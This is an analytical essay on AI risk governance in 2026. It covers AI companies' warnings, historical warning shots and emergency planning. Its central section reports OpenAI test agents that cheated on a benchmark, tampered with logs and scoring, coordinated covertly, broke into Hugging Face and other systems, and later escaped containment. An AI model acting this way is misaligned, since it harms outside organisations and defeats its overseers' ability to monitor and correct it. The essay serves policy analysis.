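AI companies could sincerely want a slowdown and still keep building, though people often cite the building as evidence that their warnings are insincere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the standard model of this problem, the prisoner's dilemma. Even if every company would rather they all slow down than all race, each does better by racing, whatever the others do, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors. A company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would therefore keep racing and ask the government to impose one on everybody, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI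 are doing. Clark made much the same complaint when he said commercial and geopolitical rivalries were "drowning out" the danger to the species.

Employees have given better evidence of sincerity. After the campaign against Bores, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid what NDTV Profit called massive pushback from OpenAI's staff. People who only wanted to make their employer's product sound impressive would have had little reason to oppose the donation.

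The argument that the companies' warnings are promotional rests mainly on timing. Anthropic has submitted a draft filing for a share offering, and OpenAI is preparing one, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. But the companies release products and raise money so often that almost any warning would fall near one or the other. Some of the warnings also concern their own models breaking into other organisations' computers, which is an unlikely way to promote a product. US regulators have since demanded information from both companies about safety incidents.

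The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that the request is a bid to burden competitors, because a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. But Lehane wants startups and small developers exempted, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for the same. The rules are therefore unlikely to be aimed at startups, but the exemptions would not help a large company just behind the leaders. Antitrust exemptions could also help the leaders, because an agreement to slow down together might protect their position.

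Companies can have several motives at once, but some future behaviour would help to tell them apart.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere concern | the company slows down at its own expense; internal documents match its public warnings | it lobbies privately against rules it supports in public |
| Promotion | warnings stay vague and stop when they begin to put off investors | it publishes findings that delay a launch or a share sale |
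| Burden on competitors | it supports costly rules only where it already complies | it supports rules that cost it more than its rivals, such as strict liability |

The record so far is mixed on whether the companies' warnings are sincere. OpenAI paused some training after the break-in at Hugging Face, a real but modest sacrifice. OpenAI's support for limiting liability in Illinois and Anthropic's weakening of its pledge both count against sincerity, although the prisoner's dilemma would also predict Anthropic's change.

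A company's motive affects how much a reader should learn from its warning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and that a company would warn about a real danger 80% of the time. If the company would also warn 60% of the time when there was no danger, because warnings are good publicity, its warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 13%. If it would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time, the same warning should raise the estimate to 47%. Nobody knows the real percentages, so governments would do better to check the claims directly where they can.

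Motive matters less to the question of who should regulate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share offering. He also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with banking regulators, who have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. That objection seems right, and it holds even if the essay was entirely sincere.

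### What governments stand to gain

Governments have their own reasons to discount AI warnings. They hope for economic growth and tax revenue, and their armed forces and intelligence agencies want the technology. Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, called the US government a "gigantic potential customer" and a public validator of new technology, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). In 2023, the British government's own risk documents listed a loss of competitiveness among the harms from AI, and avoiding that harm is a reason to go faster.

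Rivalry with China is probably the strongest of these reasons in Washington. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Each government can therefore treat a warning as a trick to help the other. Companies can use the rivalry too. Leading the Future, for example, argued that state laws like the RAISE Act would help China win.

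Governments also sometimes had reasons to play down epidemics. Chinese officials concealed the extent of SARS in early 2003, and any country that reports an outbreak risks losing tourists and trade. But these governments wanted to avoid the consequences of bad news, and none expected a larger outbreak to give it an advantage over a rival.

National interest can also make a government take a warning seriously. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the White House dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, then changed its attitude after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual cyber capabilities, in April 2026. By June the White House had halted the launch of another Anthropic model over cybersecurity. A model that can break into government computers threatens the state directly, and restricting access to it does little to weaken the US in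 its competition with China. The risk of losing control of AI is harder to act on because the most direct precaution is to slow down, and the US and China each fear that this would let the other get ahead.

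## Warning shots that can be read in several ways

Governments can dismiss a forecast about AI more easily than something that has already happened. Many AI safety researchers therefore expect strict rules only after a *warning shot*, a smaller harmful event or near miss that shows a larger harm of the same kind is possible. Several candidates occurred in 2026. The best known came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

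A warning shot is clear if it passes four tests:

- People can see the harm.
- They agree on what caused it.
- The link to the larger danger is plain.
- A remedy is at hand.

The four tests measure how hard an event is to explain away, not how much danger it reveals, so an event could fail all of them and still be the best evidence anyone will get.

The WannaCry cyber attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. In Britain it cut hospital staff off from patient records and cost the health service £92 million. The attackers used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed the update. The British government then centralised its response to cyber attacks, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank Chatham House.

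### SARS, MERS and swine flu

In 2003 SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774. Almost nine in ten cases were in mainland China and Hong Kong. SARS was a clear warning shot in the places it hit hardest. The authorities in Taipei sealed off a hospital with patients and staff inside. Scientists identified the virus within weeks, and doctors learned that they could stop it by isolating patients, tracing contacts and protecting hospital staff. In 2004 Hong Kong and Taiwan set up permanent centres for handling epidemics.

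South Korea had a similar experience with MERS in 2015. The government at first refused to name the hospitals where the disease was spreading, which made people furious. Legislators later gave health investigators access to phone and bank card records and let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency. Regulators used that power in early February 2020, when the country had confirmed fewer than 20 cases of COVID-19.

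South Korea concluded from the 186 cases in its 2015 MERS outbreak that its system had failed, while British officials used the same figure as a rough upper limit on how many cases a new disease would cause. Nobody disputed the facts, so the two countries probably read them differently because South Korea had lived through the outbreak.

Even a clear warning shot can lose its effect over time. After SARS killed 44 people in Canada, the federal government created a national public health agency in 2004. Ontario also bought about 55 million N95 masks, but let most of them expire before 2020.

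The 2009 swine flu pandemic was a much less clear warning, because the harm looked small. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide. Researchers later estimated between 150,000 and 575,000 deaths, but by then many people had decided the experts had exaggerated. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used about 6 million. Over the next decade its government let a stockpile of about a billion surgical masks shrink to 117 million. Embarrassment over the unused vaccine was probably one reason, although officials had also decided that employers should buy masks for their staff.

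### COVID-19 as a warning about the next pandemic

COVID-19 is a strong test of the idea that warning shots lead to action, because the harm was obvious. Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. If those deaths did not make governments prepare for the next pandemic, a few computer break-ins would be unlikely to make them prepare for advanced AI.

Britain has responded fairly well. In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency published its first assessment of health threats over the next five years. It includes a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus, which officials had left out before 2020, and sets out a response plan for every scenario. All four UK nations took part in Exercise PEGASUS in autumn 2025, and the UK government planned a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030.

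The UK government also said that publishing the findings of an exercise might take up to a year, rather than the three months Hallett wanted. That delay is concerning after Exercise Cygnus, because outsiders cannot press the government to act on findings they have not seen.

US pandemic preparedness has declined. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not approve the request. In March 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced about 10,000 job cuts, including 2,400 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In August the department wound down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The US left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

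Some of these cuts reflected more than the usual decline in budgets between crises. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, justified ending the vaccine projects by claiming that mRNA vaccines had not protected people well against respiratory infections. Most public health experts drew the opposite lesson from COVID-19.

Governments also adopted a Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly in May 2025. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, and no country could sign the agreement until governments had agreed on the annex. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues judged that critical guidance, including on fair access to vaccines and long-term funding, was still missing or non-binding.

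*Pandemic security needs national leadership* (2025), an editorial in *Science*, argues that the tools and networks already exist but governments have yet to commit to paying for and using them. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the poor record to disputes over where the virus came from, distrust of experts, and the ease with which governments could blame each other. People agreed that COVID-19 was terrible but disagreed about what had caused the disaster and which remedies had worked.

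Timing may also have mattered. Peter (2025) asked about this on an online forum, in *Has anyone done research on why Covid-19 didn't become a bigger warning*. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, replied that global health security organisations had been too busy with the outbreak to look beyond it until about mid-2021, and that by the time anyone was serious about a treaty, the opportunity had passed. Another commenter had heard that US officials were tired of spending money on pandemics. These are only personal impressions, but they fit what Congress did in 2022.

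### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a message for other agents it was not supposed to contact. Later that month an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access, but the managers who handled security in July did not know how significant these findings were. In early July the agents overloaded an internal system. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to delete the agents' message board, and restarted the tests. The agents soon set up a new board and got back onto the internet.

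The AI systems were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit software flaws. They broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and had gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters by 19 July, when OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm. On 20 July, 69 days after the first message, OpenAI connected the activity with the break-in, which Hugging Face had already made public.

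The direct harm was small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents also obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messages, and broke into an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) adds that they got into accounts on four other services. Nobody was injured, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

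Early press coverage, such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), described the agents as trying to steal the answers to the test. Outside investigators reached a different conclusion after six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR, with help from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

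In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with the logs. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Nothing they learned from it could have raised their scores, because they had read about a stricter version of the scoring than OpenAI was using.

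The agents were pursuing an ordinary goal, which is less sinister than wanting to escape or seize power, but this is only partly reassuring because they did serious things to achieve it. OpenAI published reasoning in which some agents recognised that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised. One of them paused, and another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents also stopped working on their own task to help the group.

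The investigation was also narrow. It covered mainly 7 to 13 July, so the investigators did not determine when OpenAI first knew about the problem. Senator Josh Hawley complained that they could not question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had removed many details about it from the report. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself later called for independent inquiries into root causes and acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

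### Breaches that got less attention

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its records, and it found three cases of its models breaking into outside organisations during tests. Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta disclosed a case of its own on 6 August. California has since alleged other incidents at OpenAI, involving Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and a public library of software.

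*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), a newsletter post, argues that very little about the Hugging Face break-in was new. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. In April 2026 the company disclosed that another model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. Few people noticed the disclosure, which was deep inside a 244-page document.

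The most harmful case got very little attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, including tax files and records of domestic violence victims. The Hugging Face agents took far less data but set off a national debate in the US.

The post's explanation is that the AI companies themselves presented the later incidents as important, whereas lesser-known security firms had revealed the details of the Mexican attack. A simpler explanation is that a human attacker directed the Mexican operation, so people could treat it as ordinary crime with better tools, while nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Both are plausible, and neither has much to do with the size of the harm.

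If presentation matters this much, companies have a lot of influence over which incidents become warnings. The Californian complaint alleges that, as of November, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested this allegation, and it doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

### Three readings of the same events

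Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sees the break-in as early loss of control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports his view that such events are already happening, and that the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The same article reports that a United Nations scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for weeks, but it could stop them once it understood what was happening, so this was not loss of control in the full sense.

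Others blame the way OpenAI set up the test. To see what the agents could do, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) calls the result a foreseeable governance failure because OpenAI chose the system, the conditions, the goals and the safeguards.

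The break-in also looks like an ordinary security failure. The agents used passwords people had left exposed on the internet, and OpenAI was slow to detect them. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treats the break-in mainly as a warning to hospitals, utilities and banks to improve their defences. OpenAI at first took a similar view and only later came to see misalignment as the cause, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

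Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the spread of WannaCry, thought OpenAI's first disclosure was more publicity than apology. He may be right about the tone, but OpenAI is not the only source for the later evidence that hundreds of agents worked together.

These readings are compatible, because weak security explains how the agents got in, the test explains why they were so persistent, and misalignment explains why they ignored limits that some of them had recognised. But the remedy depends on which problem was the main one. OpenAI should be able to prevent a repeat by isolating its agents better if the main problem was the test or the security, but if it was the agents' behaviour, better isolation will help only until they find another way out.

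Later events favour the second view. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped again and contacted an outside chatbot. The company noticed within minutes, but nobody stopped the run for another two hours. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone not authorised to read it, but never ran them. The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubted that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents.

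| Test | SARS, in Taiwan | COVID-19, for the next pandemic | Hugging Face, for loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible harm | yes | yes | little harm, but a vivid story |
| Agreed cause | yes | the virus, but not its origin or who was to blame | no |
| Plain link to the larger danger | yes | mostly | disputed |
| Remedy at hand | yes | yes, but politically divisive | for security, yes; for misalignment, only partly |

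The link to a larger danger is the hardest to establish. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the break-in was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. Amodei has predicted that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. They could both be right, but nobody can tell from the break-in alone how quickly agents will improve or whether defenders will keep up. Sceptics can accept everything the investigators found and still expect companies to fix the problem.

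People can also blame AI for incidents it didn't cause. In November 2026, computer failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said on television that an unnamed contact in the technology business thought superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports more ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. Such false alarms will probably make the next real incident easier to dismiss.

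### What followed

American officials reacted quickly. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Some officials were unclear about the facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the main model involved was only for internal use.

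Members of Congress used the break-in to support different proposals. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* describes a bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to build "kill switches" into their models. Jay Obernolte wanted more resources for the federal centre that tests AI, and Lori Trahan wanted an oversight law. Each proposal makes sense under some reading of the event, but together they suggest that Congress had not agreed on what went wrong.

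Hawley opened an investigation on 9 September and held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) reports that Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, and that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. Liability has an advantage over most of the other ideas because a company would have to pay for the damage whichever reading was correct.

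The courts may spend longer on the matter than Congress does. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition.

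Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, far too little to influence a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count many more violations, but the order he wants requiring OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance probably matters more.

OpenAI took real precautions, but the known pauses were short or limited. After the July break-in, it locked away the main model, delayed training runs for its most advanced systems and restricted internet access. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. After the September escape, it paused training and most other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The agent that wrote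 the email scripts was active a few weeks before 18 November, so OpenAI was still running some agents that autumn, though they may not have been among the paused models.

The clearest international development came in September, when the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The agreement followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that also dealt with trade and military matters, so the break-in may have had little to do with it. The channel could help in an emergency, but it does not limit what either country builds.

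This reaction has lasted longer than the reaction to the Chinese operation of November 2025, which faded within a month. A state was still bringing new legal action four months after OpenAI's disclosure. But letters, hearings and unfinished lawsuits place no new duties on AI companies, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House is voluntary.

### Which crises lead to coordination

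Wilkinson and colleagues published their study four months before the break-in, so they did not shape their conclusions to fit it. They argue that binding international rules on AI are nearly impossible at present, because the US and China both put national advantage first. A crisis could create a brief opportunity for such rules, but only if governments have prepared for it. They compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and COVID-19.

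The financial crisis led to the most lasting international rules. It hurt all the major economies at once, so they had similar reasons to cooperate. Experts understood how bank failures spread, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and could act quickly. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on new capital rules for banks. Britain improved its cyber defences after WannaCry, but few international rules followed because no international body had the authority or a plan. COVID-19 did enormous harm but, according to one assessment, led to little or no durable international system for dealing with similar threats.

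Three cases are too few to prove which conditions matter, especially since the researchers chose them to illustrate different kinds of response. All three were full crises. A near miss usually does less harm and gives governments less reason to cooperate, so the findings may be too optimistic when applied to warning shots.

By these criteria, the Hugging Face break-in resembles WannaCry more than the financial crisis. One American company's agents harmed another American company, so China and Europe could treat it as an American problem. Security experts have established authority and can recommend familiar precautions, while researchers who study misalignment have less standing with governments and fewer tested remedies. The break-in could therefore realistically lead to better security and stricter national rules for testing, but an international agreement on loss of control is much less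 likely.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements before a crisis so that governments can adopt them quickly once one happens. Their example is a US-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (a group of industrial chemicals), which was ready years before countries agreed to it in 2016. This advice is useful even to someone who doubts the larger AI warnings, because a draft takes few resources and commits nobody. But it would help only if the crisis left governments time to use the draft. Governments are most likely to agree after a crisis that hurts every major power at once, and if the cause were an AI system that nobody could stop, an agreement might come too late.

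## Who would act, and with what means

Governments that adopt an agreement during a crisis still need a domestic body with the authority and equipment to carry it out. For AI, it is often unclear which body that would be. AI looks worse off than pandemics here, since Britain had made someone responsible for pandemics before 2020. But that did not make Britain ready, and the reasons matter for deciding who should take charge of an AI emergency.

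### The department that owned pandemics

The British government assigns a lead department to almost every emergency. According to the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), the lead watches for the risk, assesses it, tries to prevent it, tests plans for it and directs the response and recovery. The lead is usually the department that already makes policy on the subject, because it has the experts and contacts. For outbreaks of infectious disease in England, the Department of Health and Social Care leads at every stage.

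The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) nevertheless concluded that the model was "fundamentally unsuited" to emergencies that affect the whole of society. It gave four reasons:

- A severe pandemic can cause economic and social crises that a health department cannot manage. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the Inquiry that no single department could "own" such a risk.
- Coordinating every other department is a huge task for one that also has its normal work to do.
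- Many decisions involve trade-offs that a health department cannot settle. If it wanted health facilities at the border, the Home Office would have to provide them. If it wanted the state to support people and businesses, the Treasury might object to the cost.
- A pandemic crosses the borders between the four UK nations, so their governments have to work together.

Once COVID-19 arrived, the Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office led the government's response in practice, rather than the department responsible for the planning.

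Officials had also divided the work among too many groups. One programme dealt with rare and very dangerous infections, while other groups dealt with pandemic influenza, and nobody properly considered whether the programme's methods could help control a pandemic. Public Health England had nine teams supporting its preparedness work, on subjects from mathematical modelling to staff training, but the health department had not made sure that together they provided a permanent ability to handle a large emergency. Auditors had warned the Welsh Government in 2012 that it also had too many planning groups, and it had done little about the problem by 2020.

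Hallett wanted the government to abolish the lead department model for whole-system emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge. Ministers rejected this, as Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* noted. In its January 2025 reply, the government kept the lead department for catastrophic risks and gave the Cabinet Office a larger role alongside it. For each of these risks, the Cabinet Office has been working on plans that specify when an emergency becomes catastrophic and who makes which decisions. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister, chairs the new Cabinet committee for resilience, although Hallett had wanted the Prime Minister or a deputy to chair it.

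The government argued that responsibility should stay with whoever understands a risk best. This is reasonable, since the Cabinet Office presumably has few experts on viruses or AI. But sharing leadership has caused trouble before. The Inquiry quoted an official review from February 2022, which found that in novel crises departments were sometimes "reluctant to take responsibility" and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. The same problem could arise in a serious AI emergency, which would almost certainly be novel.

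### Who holds AI risk in Britain

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology makes AI policy, runs the AI Security Institute and keeps the risk register that includes loss of control over AI. Under the usual rule, it would also lead the response to an AI emergency, so the claim that nobody in Britain is responsible for AI risk is exaggerated.

However, an AI emergency would probably do much of its damage in areas that other departments look after. If an AI agent spread through computer networks across the country, for example, almost every consequence would have a different lead under the UK government's 2023 list.

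| What happens | Lead department |
| --- | --- |
| Phone networks fail | Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Electricity fails in Great Britain | Energy Security and Net Zero |
| Banks cannot make payments | Treasury |
| Water supplies fail in England | Environment, Food and Rural Affairs |
| Ambulance services fail in England | Health and Social Care |
| Somebody uses AI to plan an attack with a pathogen | Home Office, in most cases |

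If several of these happened at once, several departments could claim to be in charge, or each could wait for another to act. The Cabinet Office would then advise the Prime Minister on which department should lead, and would coordinate the response until one was chosen. This fallback is sensible when an emergency develops over days, but if an AI agent can spread in hours, ministers would do better to choose the lead department beforehand, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend for each class of AI crisis.

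They also point out that no British body has the job of working out which abilities the whole government would need in an AI crisis. This gap is probably more serious than the uncertainty over who would lead. Before COVID-19, the health department knew it was responsible for pandemics but had not built a testing and tracing system that could expand quickly.

### The US Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force" (super intelligence is Trump's preferred term for AI). Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The force's other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They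 report to Trump and his chief of staff.

According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also review how the government learns about breaches and other incidents, and suggest ways to improve the federal response "under existing authorities". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the Force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, among others.

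The Force has some of what the British health department lacked, since its head can speak directly to the president and its members come from several parts of the government. But "existing authorities" means that it will look for better ways to use the powers agencies already have, and those powers may be too weak. There is no sign that the Force can give orders to agencies or companies.

Its aims also conflict. Trump wants it to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would help the US deal with the risks. That may be true of risks from foreign adversaries, but it is much less convincing for loss of control, where the most direct precaution may be to slow down. In 1974 Congress decided to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it was both promoting and regulating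 nuclear power. The British health department had no comparable conflict when it prepared for pandemic influenza.

Other parts of the government have since reorganised around the new policy. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will organise investigations and prosecutions and be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. Prosecutors might be able to charge a company whose AI agents broke into other computers, but that would come too late to stop the agents.

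On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new logo and website. Its programmes continue unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

The Force does not appear to have published any recommendations yet. If its 120 days began with the announcement, its report is due around 1 February 2027, so it is too early to call the Force a failure. For now, the US has a coordinator for AI policy, but it is unclear who would contain an AI system that nobody could control.

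### Planning for abilities instead of predictions

*Capability-based planning* means deciding which abilities a state needs to respond to a range of scenarios, without first ranking the scenarios by likelihood. Military planners have used it for decades. It suits AI because experts disagree widely about how likely each scenario is.

Mengesha and colleagues, writing in August 2026, give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, a planner can check for gaps in the government's preparations by asking who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down.

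Their method has four steps.

To get a varied set of scenarios, the researchers cover four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI and cyber attacks using AI. For each kind, they choose three questions, each with two possible answers. For cyber attacks, they ask whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI capability, and whether the system acts alone or a person approves the crucial action. The answers give eight combinations, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each one. If several fit, they take the most severe.

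A full set of combinations would produce 32 scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues report 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations presumably have no scenario.

Listing every combination of answers to a few yes-or-no questions is meant to stop planners from choosing only familiar scenarios. The US government once drew up 15 national scenarios to decide which abilities it needed, and 12 of them involved terrorism. British pandemic planners might also have benefited from listing combinations. Suppose they had asked whether a disease was influenza, whether it spread before symptoms appeared and whether existing drugs worked against it. One of the eight combinations would have been a new disease that spreads before symptoms appear and has no treatment, which describes COVID-19 quite well. The planners would still have had to choose useful questions, but it would have been harder to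 leave that combination out.

The team listed 65 capabilities, each a function applied to a target, such as cutting off (the function) an AI system that people are already using (the target). This is more precise than saying that a government needs "AI expertise", because an official can check whether anyone is able to perform each one.

**Rate each capability in each scenario.** The raters first answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates:

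- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government provide it in time without specific preparation?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it?

Raters then score how effective the capability is and how much harm using it would do to others, each from 1 to 3. They write down their reasons before giving a score. They also decide when in the scenario the government would act. The earliest moment that counts is when the need has arisen, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. This stops raters from assuming that the government knows about an attack from the start.

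The team tried several decision rules because governments have different priorities. In the table, *A* means that the capability is applicable, *N* means that it is necessary, *E* is its effectiveness, *X* is the harm to others, and *S* is the severity of the scenario, where 3 means existential.

| Rule | The capability counts if | In plain words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No regret | *A*, *E* ≥ 2, *X* ≤ 2 | it helps and does no severe harm |
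| Decisive only | *E* = 3, *X* ≤ 2 | it changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | *E* ≥ 2, *X* = 1 | it helps and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | *N*, *E* ≥ 2 | it helps and has no substitute |
| Worst case | *N*, *E* ≥ 2, *S* = 3 | the same, in existential scenarios only |

A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it qualifies, so a capability that qualifies in 9 of 28 scores 0.32. A government can change its rule without repeating the ratings.

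### What the pilot found

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Under most ranking rules, two kinds of coordination came first: mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries. If a full study found the same, ministers who disagreed about priorities could still agree on where to start.

The ranking changed considerably when only decisive capabilities counted. Mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, while cutting off AI systems already in use rose to 0.32, the highest score under that rule. Coordination helped in many scenarios but rarely decided the outcome alone.

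Mengesha and colleagues also found that the gap between the capabilities a crisis required and those a competent government could improvise varied by type of crisis. They put it at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. The gap was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyber attacks (36%) because governments already have institutions that deal with disease and computer security.

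Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 work together only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). At 98% each, the chance is 78%. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with some of the necessary capabilities may effectively have none.

This conclusion seems too strong. In the pilot, a capability counted as necessary if the response would fail without it or without other measures that depended on it. Under that definition, every link in a long chain is necessary, so a high count partly reflects the definition. Incomplete measures might still limit the damage even if they could not end the crisis.

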